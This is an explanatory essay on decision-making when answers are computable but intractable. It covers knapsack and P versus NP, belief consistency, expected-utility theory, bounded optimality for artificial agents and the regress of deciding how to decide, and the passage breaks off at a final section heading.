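# Computable but intractable questions: how to decide without the answer

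## Questions with a computable answer that nobody can compute in time

A question is computable but intractable when a known method would answer it but takes more steps than anyone can carry out before they have to act. Such questions come up when people pack and route goods, schedule a conference or design a circuit, and, less obviously, when someone tries to keep their beliefs consistent. Philosophers, decision theorists, computer scientists and cognitive scientists have all worked on how to decide what to do without the answer.

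People lack answers for different reasons. A farmer who cannot say whether it will hail in August lacks evidence, and more thought will not supply it. For other questions, no general method exists. An example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no mechanical procedure gets this right for every program and input, so the problem is uncomputable, and extra time or a bigger machine does not help.

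A person can have every relevant fact and a procedure that would turn those facts into the answer, and lack only the time to run it. In one sense this person has nothing left to learn, but they still don't know the answer. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, the logician Parikh (2007) notes that whatever someone deduces from a set of premises is already implicit in them, yet it would be absurd to say that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all its theorems. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a fact brings all its consequences to mind at once. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) quotes that remark at the start of *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, an essay on what goes wrong when people make this assumption.

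Here, a *problem* is a general question with its inputs left open, such as how best to load a van. An *instance* is that question with the inputs filled in, such as how best to load this van with these boxes. A problem is *computable* if some mechanical procedure always gives the answer after finitely many steps. A computable problem is *intractable* if every known procedure for solving it needs more time or memory on some inputs than anyone could supply.

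### Loading a van

In the knapsack problem, for example, each item has a weight and a value, and the knapsack has a weight limit. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within the limit.

Brute force always finds the answer by listing every possible set of items, adding up the weights in each, discarding the sets that are too heavy, and keeping the most valuable of the rest. But the list doubles in length with each added item, because each item is either in or out. Three items give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets, and n items give 2^n.

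| Items | Possible sets | Time at a billion sets a second | Time on a machine a thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 36.5 years | 13 days |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37,000 years | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years | 4 × 10^10 years |

For 100 items, the slower machine needs nearly 3,000 times the present age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because adding ten items multiplies the number of sets by 2^10, or 1,024.

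### How the work grows

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to pair 20 applicants with 20 jobs, but if we know which applicants suit which jobs, a fast procedure can determine whether everyone can have a suitable one without searching through all the pairings. Jack Edmonds found such a procedure for a more general version of this matching problem in 1965, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* recounts. Similarly, Euclid's algorithm takes at most 2,000 divisions to determine whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor. But finding the prime factors of one such number is, in general, probably beyond all the computing equipment and methods now available.

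We therefore need to measure how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer, using the best possible procedure. By convention, complexity theorists measure the *worst case*, which is the largest number of steps the procedure needs on any input of length n. If that number is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, the procedure runs in *polynomial time*. Doubling the input length quadruples the work for a procedure that takes n^2 steps, whereas adding a single item is enough to double the work for one that takes 2^n steps.

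An algorithm can be much faster than brute force and still take exponential time, which makes it too slow to solve large cases. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns home. For n cities, brute force checks up to n! tours (n × (n−1) × … × 1). In 1962, Richard Bellman showed how to solve the problem in about 2^n × n^2 steps. At a billion steps a second, his method cuts the time for 20 cities from 77 years to under half a second, but it would still take about 130,000 years for 60 cities.

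Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing a function is a property of the function itself, just as uncomputability is. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains his view that some functions are impossible to compute, some are easy, and some are computable but intrinsically harder.

### P, NP and a gap that nobody has proved

To compare problems, theorists put them in yes-or-no form. The van question becomes whether any load within the weight limit is worth at least £5,000. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a person can check a yes-answer in polynomial time, given a suitable piece of extra information called a certificate. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) The van problem is in NP because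 a packing list can serve as the certificate. Anyone who has the list can check it by adding up the weights and values, though finding such a list may be much harder.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. Problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time procedure turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B can then solve A quickly by translating the instance and solving the result. An NP-hard problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP. If it is also in NP, it is *NP-complete*.

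In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the basic statements in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Many other problems were later shown to be NP-complete, including the yes-or-no versions of the travelling salesman and knapsack problems. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would give a polynomial-time method for all of them.

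Every problem in P is also in NP, since anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem in NP can also be solved quickly, and nobody has proved it either way. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ, but a proof looks distant. Researchers have found three formal barriers, each of which rules out a large family of proof techniques.

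Most claims of intractability are therefore conditional. "This problem is intractable" usually means "this problem is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time procedure solves all its instances". The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s prove unconditionally that some computable problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved this for any problem in NP. The evidence that factoring is intractable, on which much internet cryptography depends, is weaker than the evidence for NP-complete problems such as knapsack. Factoring is probably not NP-complete, given strong evidence against it, and a quantum computer could in principle factor numbers in polynomial time.

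The missing proof matters little to someone who has to load a van by Thursday, because a fast procedure that nobody has found can't help them by then. This is why the definition of intractable above covers only known procedures. The missing proof matters more to anyone claiming that a question will remain intractable.

### Does polynomial mean feasible?

The *Cobham-Edmonds thesis* is the claim that a function is feasibly computable if and only if some reasonable kind of machine computes it in polynomial time. The idea goes back to the two papers of 1965.

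Polynomial time is a reasonable place to draw the line, partly because the line hardly depends on the machine. A Turing machine, the simple device with a paper tape that Turing used to define computation, has to move along its tape one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can jump to any place in its memory. But the Turing machine can imitate the computer by at most cubing the number of steps, and the cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. A polynomial procedure that calls another as a subroutine also remains polynomial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people can solve a problem reliably across the range of cases they care about, this is typically because someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

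However, the thesis fails in both directions if it is read as an exact equation. It classes a procedure that takes n^1000 steps as feasible, though that procedure is hopeless even on an input of length two. It classes a procedure that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps as infeasible, though on an input of length ten million it finishes after 1,024 steps, while an n^2 procedure needs 10^14, or a little over a day at a billion steps a second. These cases are contrived, but satisfiability is a more ordinary example. It is NP-complete, yet methods that take exponential time only in the worst case quickly solve many of the instances that people meet in practice.

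The thesis concerns whole problems and how their running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, but a person making a decision has one instance and a deadline. If the problem is NP-hard, no known method is fast on every input, though the input in question may still be easy. Even a problem in P may take too long to solve before the answer is needed.

### Checking one's own beliefs

Planning problems such as knapsack are the familiar cases, but the same difficulty arises for belief. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak worked out what it would take to check that one's beliefs do not contradict each other, which sounds like the least one could ask of a rational person.

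The mechanical way to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent is to use a truth table. It has one row for each way of assigning true or false to the independent propositions that the beliefs are about, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. With n propositions, there are 2^n rows. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagines a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Running nonstop since the big bang, which Cherniak dates to 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows. A table for just 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10^41 rows, and a rough inventory of an adult mind in the same article allows 100,000 entries for factual and common-sense knowledge alone.

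Other writers give a slightly larger number. With 140 propositions, the table has 2^140 rows, about 1.4 × 10^42. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives this figure but mistakenly describes it as the number of *pairs* of beliefs to check. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, and at a minute each, one person could check them in about a month of office hours. But checking every pair would not show that the beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone believes that the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, that it is not on Monday, and that it is not on Tuesday. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot.

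The astronomical number in the example applies only to one crude method. Checking beliefs of this kind for consistency is the satisfiability problem again, so quicker methods will often work. The general claim that no method stays fast for every set of beliefs rests on the NP-completeness of satisfiability and the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

Many theories of rationality require more than this simple kind of consistency. Their ideal agent can tell whether any given statement follows from any given premises in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Alonzo Church had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Cherniak found no earlier discussion of the point and took this as a sign that philosophers were not paying attention to scale. Such an idealisation demands something uncomputable as well as something intractable. Cherniak had already argued in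 an earlier article, *Minimal Rationality* (1981), that a creature can count as having beliefs and desires with much less than perfect deductive ability.

### Why it is more than an engineering matter

Aaronson's 2011 essay argues that philosophers should care how long a computation takes, even when they know a question is computable. Engineers can worry about whether it takes 10 seconds or 20, but it is harder to leave them the difference between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds. Complexity theory deals with gaps of that order, which Aaronson compares to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

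Part of the argument is that the divide between polynomial and exponential growth is neither too fine nor too coarse. A factor of two in running time is too fine a distinction to matter philosophically, because it depends on the hardware and on incidental choices about how to set up the problem. The divide between finite and infinite is too coarse, because it misses differences that people care about, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. The divide between polynomial and exponential growth captures those differences and stays the same when the hardware changes.

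Aaronson gives the example of a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. In the 1920s David Hilbert had hoped for a mechanical procedure that would settle every mathematical statement, but in the 1930s Gödel, Church and Turing showed that there is none. Gödel's letter asked about a smaller task, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is computable, because a machine can check every string up to that length, about 2^n of them if the symbols are written as bits. For n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the machine finishes. But Gödel observed that if a machine needed only a number of steps proportional to n or n^2, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. One could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about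 the problem. Asking whether the task can be done in a number of steps proportional to any fixed power of n gives the P versus NP question. On Aaronson's reading, the part of Hilbert's hope that remains open is whether a machine can do this smaller task efficiently.

The distinction between what is computable and what is feasible also matters for arguments about what machines cannot do. Suppose two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before the first is satisfied that the second is conscious. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply the second person would make at each stage. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but because it is finite, the second person's side of the conversation is computable. Anyone who thinks that no machine could produce those replies therefore has to argue from the resources it would need.

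Aaronson claims only that complexity theory is useful to people working on the old problems, not that it dissolves any of them, and one of his examples shows both its use and its limits. The largest known prime in 2011 was p = 2^43112609 − 1. The first prime larger than p exists and is uniquely picked out by that description, and a simple search would eventually find it, since there is always a prime between a number and its double. Still, nobody would say that they know this prime, so describing it doesn't break the record. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a procedure for writing out the digits of p in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but no comparably fast procedure that provably produces the next prime.

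This makes knowing a number depend on which algorithms people have, which seems right. It also inherits the weakness of the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which equates feasible computation with polynomial time. Cramér's conjecture says that the gap between neighbouring primes of n digits never exceeds roughly n^2. According to Aaronson, a proof of it would make the next prime after p a known one, because the search would then provably take polynomial time. But p has about 13 million digits, so the proof would only guarantee that the search ends within something like 10^14 candidates, each 13 million digits long.

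## What counts as deciding well without the answer

Someone who cannot compute the best load still has to load the van, and some ways of choosing a load are better than others. The usual standard for judging them in decision theory is expected utility, which is calculated for each option by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The best choice is the option with the highest total.

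Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave this theory its best-known foundation in 1954, pointed out in 1967 that it makes no allowance for the work of thinking. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be improved by allowing for this work, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) starts from that question, and much of the work on limited agents tries to answer it.

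### What expected utility asks of people

Savage's theory starts from preferences between acts. An act has a definite consequence in each possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, keeps you dry if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't. The first of Savage's seven axioms requires the agent to rank all the acts. Given any two, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent, and the preferences must never run in a circle. Three more axioms make it possible to separate the agent's beliefs from their values, and the rest are technical. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven chooses as if they had a probability for every state and a utility for every consequence, and maximised expected utility.

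Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that even the first axiom is too demanding. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. A shopper choosing among just ten can form 2^10 = 1,024 bundles, and a complete ranking of those bundles has to settle 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairwise comparisons.

The number of pairs overstates the work, as the truth-table count did for beliefs. If the shopper's preferences are transitive, a good sorting method can rank the 1,024 bundles with fewer than 10,000 comparisons, and finding the single best bundle takes only 1,023. Bossaerts and colleagues have a stronger argument that does not depend on listing the bundles. If a bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values, choosing the best bundle within a budget is the knapsack problem with prices in place of weights. That problem is NP-hard,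 so no known method finds the best bundle quickly in every case.

Defenders of the theory often reply that Savage only claimed people choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. The theory doesn't describe how people think, they say, so it doesn't matter how hard the calculation would be. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if a person's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, the person has somehow solved it, so it was not intractable. They add that defenders who make the "as if" reply can no longer claim that the theory offers advice. If beliefs and utilities are just whatever numbers fit the choices, nobody can tell the chooser that a belief is misguided or that there is a better way to learn.

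The first of these answers works against the claim that people choose optimally in every case, but it does not rule out that they do so in the cases they usually meet, which may be easy. Bossaerts and colleagues report that when participants had up to five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items, about 77% found the best set in the easiest instances and about 7% in the hardest. So the "as if" description fits some choices well and others badly, even with a dozen items. Whether people *ought* to maximise expected utility is a separate question.

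### Does an ideal that nobody can reach still apply?

One response is to keep the ideal and treat human limits like friction in physics. A philosopher might first describe an agent with unlimited time and memory, much as physicists first work out how a body would move without friction, and then count real people as more rational the closer they come to that agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a weakness in this comparison. Physicists add the friction back in to get a more accurate model, whereas philosophers who theorise about ideal agents often treat the first result as final.

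The principle that "ought implies can" poses a more direct challenge. Suppose a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift it, so most people would say she has no duty to lift it, though she may have a duty to phone for help. If the principle also applies to thinking, then nobody is required to make the choice that an intractable computation would identify as best.

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that the principle fails for belief. In the kind of case they had in mind, all the evidence shows that a woman's son committed a crime, but she is psychologically unable to believe it. Her evidence still seems to support believing that he is guilty. They also pointed out that a teacher can set a standard for an A that most students will never reach. According to the Encyclopedia, the grading example is weaker than it looks, because some student can presumably reach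 the standard. A teacher who gave an A only for a proof that 0 = 1 would be unreasonable. It's also unclear whether the example of the mother applies to action, which is what matters to someone loading a van.

Loading the van also differs from lifting the truck. The loader is physically able to put the best set of boxes in the van, and might even do so by luck, but has no method for identifying that set in time. So "ought implies can" does not refute the claim that this load would be the best one to take. It does count against blaming the loader for missing it, and it makes "choose the best load" poor advice, since the loader can't work out from it what to do next. The best load can still be used as a standard for grading results.

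Perhaps the ideal at least gives a direction to move in. Coming nearer to it makes the loader better off if that means getting a more valuable load for no extra time or effort. But it might also mean carrying out as much of the ideal procedure as time allows, which can go badly. Suppose a computer checks the possible loads of 100 boxes one by one, in binary counting order, at a billion loads a second. After an hour it has checked 3.6 × 10^12 loads, none of which contains any of the last 58 boxes. A person who spent five minutes putting in whatever looked valuable for its weight would probably do better, even though that method doesn't resemble the ideal one.

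The same thing happens with belief. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, the psychologist Davis discusses the common assumption that limited agents should approximate ideal statistical reasoning. He points out that for many statistical reasoning problems, even approximating the answer to any fixed accuracy is intractable in general. Where approximation is feasible, a cruder method that doesn't try to imitate the ideal can still outperform the approximation with the same resources. So the advice to approximate the ideal needs evidence, in each case, of how well the approximation performs.

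### Judging the thinking as well as the choice

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who founded the study of bounded rationality, shifted the standard for deciding well from what an agent chooses to how the agent chooses it. A theory of *substantive* rationality is about what we should prefer, intend or believe, while a theory of *procedural* rationality is about how we should work that out. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) reports in *Inquiry under bounds* that Simon saw this shift as the fundamental turn in the subject. Thorstad concludes that if Simon was right, the central task is to say what makes inquiry rational for agents with limits.

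Under a procedural standard, a loader who searches sensibly for ten minutes and then drives off has decided well, even if a better load existed. Simon recommended *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. On a common reading, he meant this as the standard itself, not as a second best for people who can't optimise.

But that leaves open what makes one procedure better than another. Christopher Cherniak proposes a minimum standard, which he calls minimal rationality. On his account, an agent must carry out some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. When its beliefs are inconsistent, it must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies. Cherniak thinks it would be irrational to demand more, because people usually have something more useful to do than make their beliefs perfectly consistent.

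This is a plausible account of what it takes to be an agent at all, but it gives little help in choosing a procedure. Someone who removed a few inconsistencies, and only occasionally, would pass. Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a similar worry in 1990 when he asked whether the conditions are rich enough to characterise agency. Cherniak also has a theory of feasible inferences, which requires more of people when, given how human memory works, the relevant information is within reach. This theory helps more, but it still describes the minimum an agent must meet rather than what an agent should aim for.

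John Pollock, a philosopher who also worked on artificial intelligence, doubted that there is always a best plan to aim for. A person might make 300 decisions in a week. If each had only two options, there would be 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible plans for the week, even without contingencies such as the car not starting. Nobody could compare them all. Pollock also argued that there is no way to define an optimal plan that makes it reasonable to expect one to exist. If he is right, an agent can't reasonably expect to find the best plan even with unlimited computing power. He recommended adopting a master plan that is good enough and improving it piece by piece as new information and new reasoning come in.

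Other theorists still aim to maximise expected utility, but they include the time and effort of deliberation in the calculation. The statistician I. J. Good called this *Type II rationality* (Type I leaves them out). On this standard it can be rational to leave the digit of π uncomputed, because working it out may take more time and effort than the bet is worth.

Psychologists use a similar idea to explain human behaviour. In what Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call *resource-rational analysis*, researchers assume that the mind uses its limited time and memory well, putting more effort into a question only while the gain in accuracy justifies it. Apparent errors can then look sensible. For example, people's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. According to Davis, certain sampling methods produce the same pattern when each further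 sample uses up limited resources and the agent stops at the best point.

Results like this show that a bias is compatible with good use of limited resources, but not that the people involved are using their resources well, because the researcher has chosen which method and which costs to put in the model. Davis also objects that researchers usually fix how the mind represents a problem and then look for the best way to work with that representation, although a different one might have made the problem easier. An agent also has to cope with many tasks and cannot prepare the best method for each one, which is a reason to assess its whole way of working over all the situations it is likely to meet.

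### The best program for the machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this into an exact standard. They compared four definitions of rational behaviour, looking for one that people who build artificial agents could satisfy. Chess under tournament rules, where a player who runs out of time loses, shows how the four differ.

| Standard | What has to be best | A chess program that met it |
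|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action at every moment | Would always make the best move in time. No such program exists |
| Calculative rationality | The action eventually returned, judged as of when thinking began | Would find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | The combination of computations and action for each decision | Would examine whichever positions led to the best move it could find in time, if choosing them took no time |
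| Bounded optimality | The program, given a machine and a range of environments | Would score as many points on average as any program on that computer could |

Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's Type II rationality as metalevel rationality. Its weakness is that choosing which computations to perform is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. They avoid this by asking which program the agent should run, since the program does all of the agent's thinking, including any thinking about how to think.

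An *agent function* assigns an action to every possible history of what the agent has perceived. Doing nothing while still computing counts as an action. A machine M can run some set of programs, L_M, and each program produces one agent function when it runs on M. The functions that M can produce this way are *feasible* for M. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable, because the program has to return the right output at the right moment on M.

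Now let V(l, M, E) be the value of what happens when machine M runs program l in environment E. If the environment is uncertain, take the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M,

which means a program whose value is at least as high as that of any other program M can run. Perfect rationality uses the same formula but takes the maximum over all agent functions, feasible or not. The difference ensures that at least one program always meets the new standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and under tournament conditions one or more of them must have the best expected score at chess. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which.

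Bounded optimality becomes informative when the environments vary so much that no program on the machine could store all the answers, because the best program then has to do some computing. If there were only one van and one set of boxes, the best program would print the best load without computing anything. That program exists, but somebody would already have to know the answer to write it. Thorstad's post *Inquiry under bounds (Part 1: Introduction)*, which introduces his book, separates internal bounds, such as limited cognitive ability, from external ones, which come from people's environments. Russell and Subramanian's definition includes internal bounds in M and external ones in E.

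### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian worked the idea out in full for a simulated mail sorter. A camera photographs each envelope, and the machine reads the postcode and puts the letter in a bin. The machine scores 1 for the right bin, 0 for the wrong one, and a value the designer can set for sending the letter to a reject pile. It has to act by the time the next letter arrives. It has several reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate.

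With a known deadline, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, it runs the procedure with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time. When the deadline is uncertain, it can help to run several procedures in order, starting with a quick one, so that some answer is ready if the deadline comes early.

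Suppose a machine has three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs them in that order, the first finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7, but the third cannot finish before the deadline. The deadline has a 0.5 chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 0.3 chance of falling after 7, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the most accurate procedure gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running only the 5-second procedure gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so in this example the sequence ties with the best single procedure.

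In the full simulation, which had 40 procedures and random arrival times, the best sequence and the best single procedure both did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence outperformed the single procedure by about 7% with no extra computing power. Its lead grew when arrival times became more variable. Having a quick answer before starting on a slow one is useful when you don't know how much time you have.

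The designer in this example knew a lot in advance, including how accurate each procedure was and how often letters arrived. Russell and Subramanian partly relax this assumption by letting the designer learn from examples. If the learned procedures fall short of the best ones by at most ε, and the estimates of their quality are wrong by at most ε_q, then with high probability the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. The designer still has to know the running times and arrival times.

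For anything much more complicated than a mail sorter, strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser version, modelled on the way complexity theorists ignore constant factors. A program l is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are fixed numbers k and n_0 such that, for every rival program l′ and all environments of complexity n greater than n_0,

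V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. On hard enough problems, the program would match any rival if its machine were faster by a constant factor, so it is, as they put it, "basically along the right lines".

One program can handle many different deadlines if it runs on a faster machine. It first runs a program designed for a deadline of one unit of time, then one designed for two units, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the real deadline is t. The first program in the series designed for at least t units is designed for less than 2t, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4t in total. A machine four times faster therefore finishes them before t. So if each program is the best for its own deadline, an agent that doesn't know the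 real deadline needs a machine at most four times faster to do as well as one that does. The agent still needs a signal that time is up, or a target for when the answer is good enough.

This comes close to advice a person could use, which is to get a quick answer first and then spend about twice as long on a better one. But k has to be reasonably small, because a program that needs a machine a million times faster to match its rivals may be hopeless on the one you have.

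### Deciding how to decide how to decide

In 1954, Savage suspected that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The economist Conlisk sets out this regress in simple notation in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). Let P be the original problem, such as which load to take. Let F(P) be the problem of how much effort to put into P, given that effort uses scarce resources. Solving F(P) uses them too, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on without end. F(P) is also often harder than P, so it is odd to assume that someone who can't find the best load can find the best amount of time to spend looking for it.

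People do stop at some point, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, a 2014 article, asks what would make it *rational* to stop at a finite level. Conlisk's practical advice to economists is to work with P and F(P) and leave out the rest, because the higher problems are too convoluted to describe what anyone does. He considers a better justification, that people might learn from experience how much effort a kind of problem deserves. This works only if the right amount of effort stays the same from one problem to the next and people actually settle on it. Conlisk calls these conditions delicate and allows that stopping at F(P) may be only a convenience.

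Lipman showed that the regress need not make the theory inconsistent. Suppose a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. They are unsure what the gamble pays, so their list of options should include ways to find out, such as using a calculator. But they may not know whether the calculator can handle the number, so the list should also include ways to find that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman asks whether the list ever becomes complete, meaning that it includes every way the person can reduce their uncertainty about anything on it.

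Lipman proves that the list of options can be completed, though this may take more steps than can be counted with 1, 2, 3 and so on, so he continues the count with the infinite numbers of set theory. The economist, not the person deciding, extends the list, in order to describe the person's situation fully. Once the list is complete, Lipman argues, the person can only be choosing whatever option on it seems best to them. We can then say without contradiction that someone with limited powers of reasoning chooses optimally.

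That partly answers Savage's question about paradox. It is less useful as a standard for deciding well, because "optimal" here means best as the person perceives it, and Lipman accepts that those perceptions may be seriously flawed. His proof also takes them as given and doesn't show how to construct the complete list. Conlisk still doubts that sequences like P, F(P), F(F(P)) will often converge, or that the limit would describe a real decision-maker if they did. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin draws on the regress and two other topics to question whether optimising is enough for rationality, as even theorists of bounded rationality usually accept.

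Judging whole programs does stop the regress in one place. Deciding how long to think takes time on the machine, and any delay affects how well the agent does, so every level of thinking is already counted. A program that acts at once, without first deciding how long to think, can be the best one, and the agent running it doesn't need to have worked out that it is.

But the definition leaves out the work of finding the program. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian give methods that find the best sequence of n procedures in about n^2 steps under some patterns of arrival. John Binder showed that any method needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case if the pattern can be anything and the method can only look up the chance of a deadline by a given time. Nobody knows how to find the best program for chess. So bounded optimality guarantees that the agent can run the best program,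 but finding that program may be intractable for the designer.

The designer is still usually better placed than the agent. A sorting machine handles so many letters that a week spent choosing its program adds very little time per letter, while a second wasted on each letter adds up to a long delay. The designer can also work before any deadline starts to run. People get some of the same benefit when they choose their own habits in a quiet moment, though their time for that is limited too. The benefit disappears when a problem comes up only once, because designing a method for it is then part of trying to solve it.

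In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), Thorstad treats the regress as one of a group of paradoxes about limited agents and looks for a single solution. In *Inquiry under bounds* he calls his account of rational inquiry "the reason-responsiveness consequentialist view". The name combines the idea that an inquiry's consequences matter to how good it is with the idea that a rational inquirer responds to the reasons for inquiring in one way rather than another. The second idea helps with the regress if people can respond to a reason without first deliberating about whether to. A loader who notices that the last ten minutes of rearranging boxes have gained nothing has a reason to stop, and can act on it without calculating how long the calculation should have taken.

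## Finding out whether your own case is hard

It is worth checking whether you can find the best load before accepting a worse one. An NP-hardness proof doesn't settle this, because it concerns the hardest inputs and doesn't establish how common those are or whether yours is one of them. No single input is slow for every program, since some program just prints the right answer to it. So the practical question is how long the methods you have will take on your input.

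Five checks help, roughly in order of effort:

1. State the question exactly.
2. Look for a known hardness proof.
3. Look for a feature of the input that stays small.
4. Run an exact solver with a time limit.
5. If larger inputs are coming, time the solver on inputs of growing size before predicting how long those will take.

### The exact question and the known proofs

Small changes to a question can make it much harder or much easier. Matching applicants to jobs is easy, but if each applicant also needs a room, and only certain combinations of applicant, job and room are allowed, the problem becomes NP-complete. Loading sand and gravel is easier than loading boxes, because you can take the materials in order of value per kilogram and fill the remaining capacity with part of a heap, which always gives the best load. An exact statement of your question should include the number of items,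 the size of the numbers, and whether you need the best load or only one worth £5,000.

A hardness proof works by translating a known hard problem into the new one, and it is easy to get this backwards. Anyone can rewrite the applicants-and-jobs problem as a satisfiability problem, but that only shows that satisfiability is at least as hard as matching. (The translation may still be useful, because it lets you use a satisfiability solver.)

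A correct proof that your problem is hard is a good reason to stop looking for a method that is fast on every input. But the proof may not cover your version of the problem if it relies on inputs with features yours lack, such as enormous numbers or tangled networks. Failing to find a proof is only weak evidence that the problem is easy, since nobody has found one for factoring, which still seems to be hard.

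### Small numbers

In the knapsack problem, the feature that stays small may be the weight limit. If the weights are whole numbers, *dynamic programming* finds the best load by solving smaller versions of the problem and storing the answers. Suppose a bag holds 5 kg, and the choice is between a lamp (2 kg, £30), a radio (3 kg, £40) and a heater (4 kg, £50). Each entry in this table is the highest value, in pounds, that fits within a given limit:

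| Items considered | 0 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lamp, radio | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Lamp, radio, heater | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

Each row comes from the one above. For the last entry, leaving out the heater gives £70. Taking it gives £50 plus the best use of the remaining 1 kg, which is nothing. In general, if item i has weight w_i and value v_i,

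best(i, w) = max[ best(i−1, w), v_i + best(i−1, w − w_i) ],

where the second option is available only if the item fits.

With n items and a weight limit of W, the table has about n × W entries, and each takes a couple of steps. If a van holds 1,000 kg and weights are recorded to the nearest 100 g, W is 10,000. For 100 boxes, filling the table takes about a million steps, or roughly a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second. Listing every possible set of boxes would take 4 × 10^13 years at the same speed.

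This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of knapsack, because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, and even a large number takes few digits to write. Adding one digit to every weight and to the limit makes the input slightly longer but multiplies the work by ten. If someone recorded the same boxes to the nearest microgram, the table would need about 10^14 steps, which would take a computer more than a day. The hardness proofs rely on numbers with many digits, so they don't rule out a method that is fast when the numbers are small.

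### A few awkward parts

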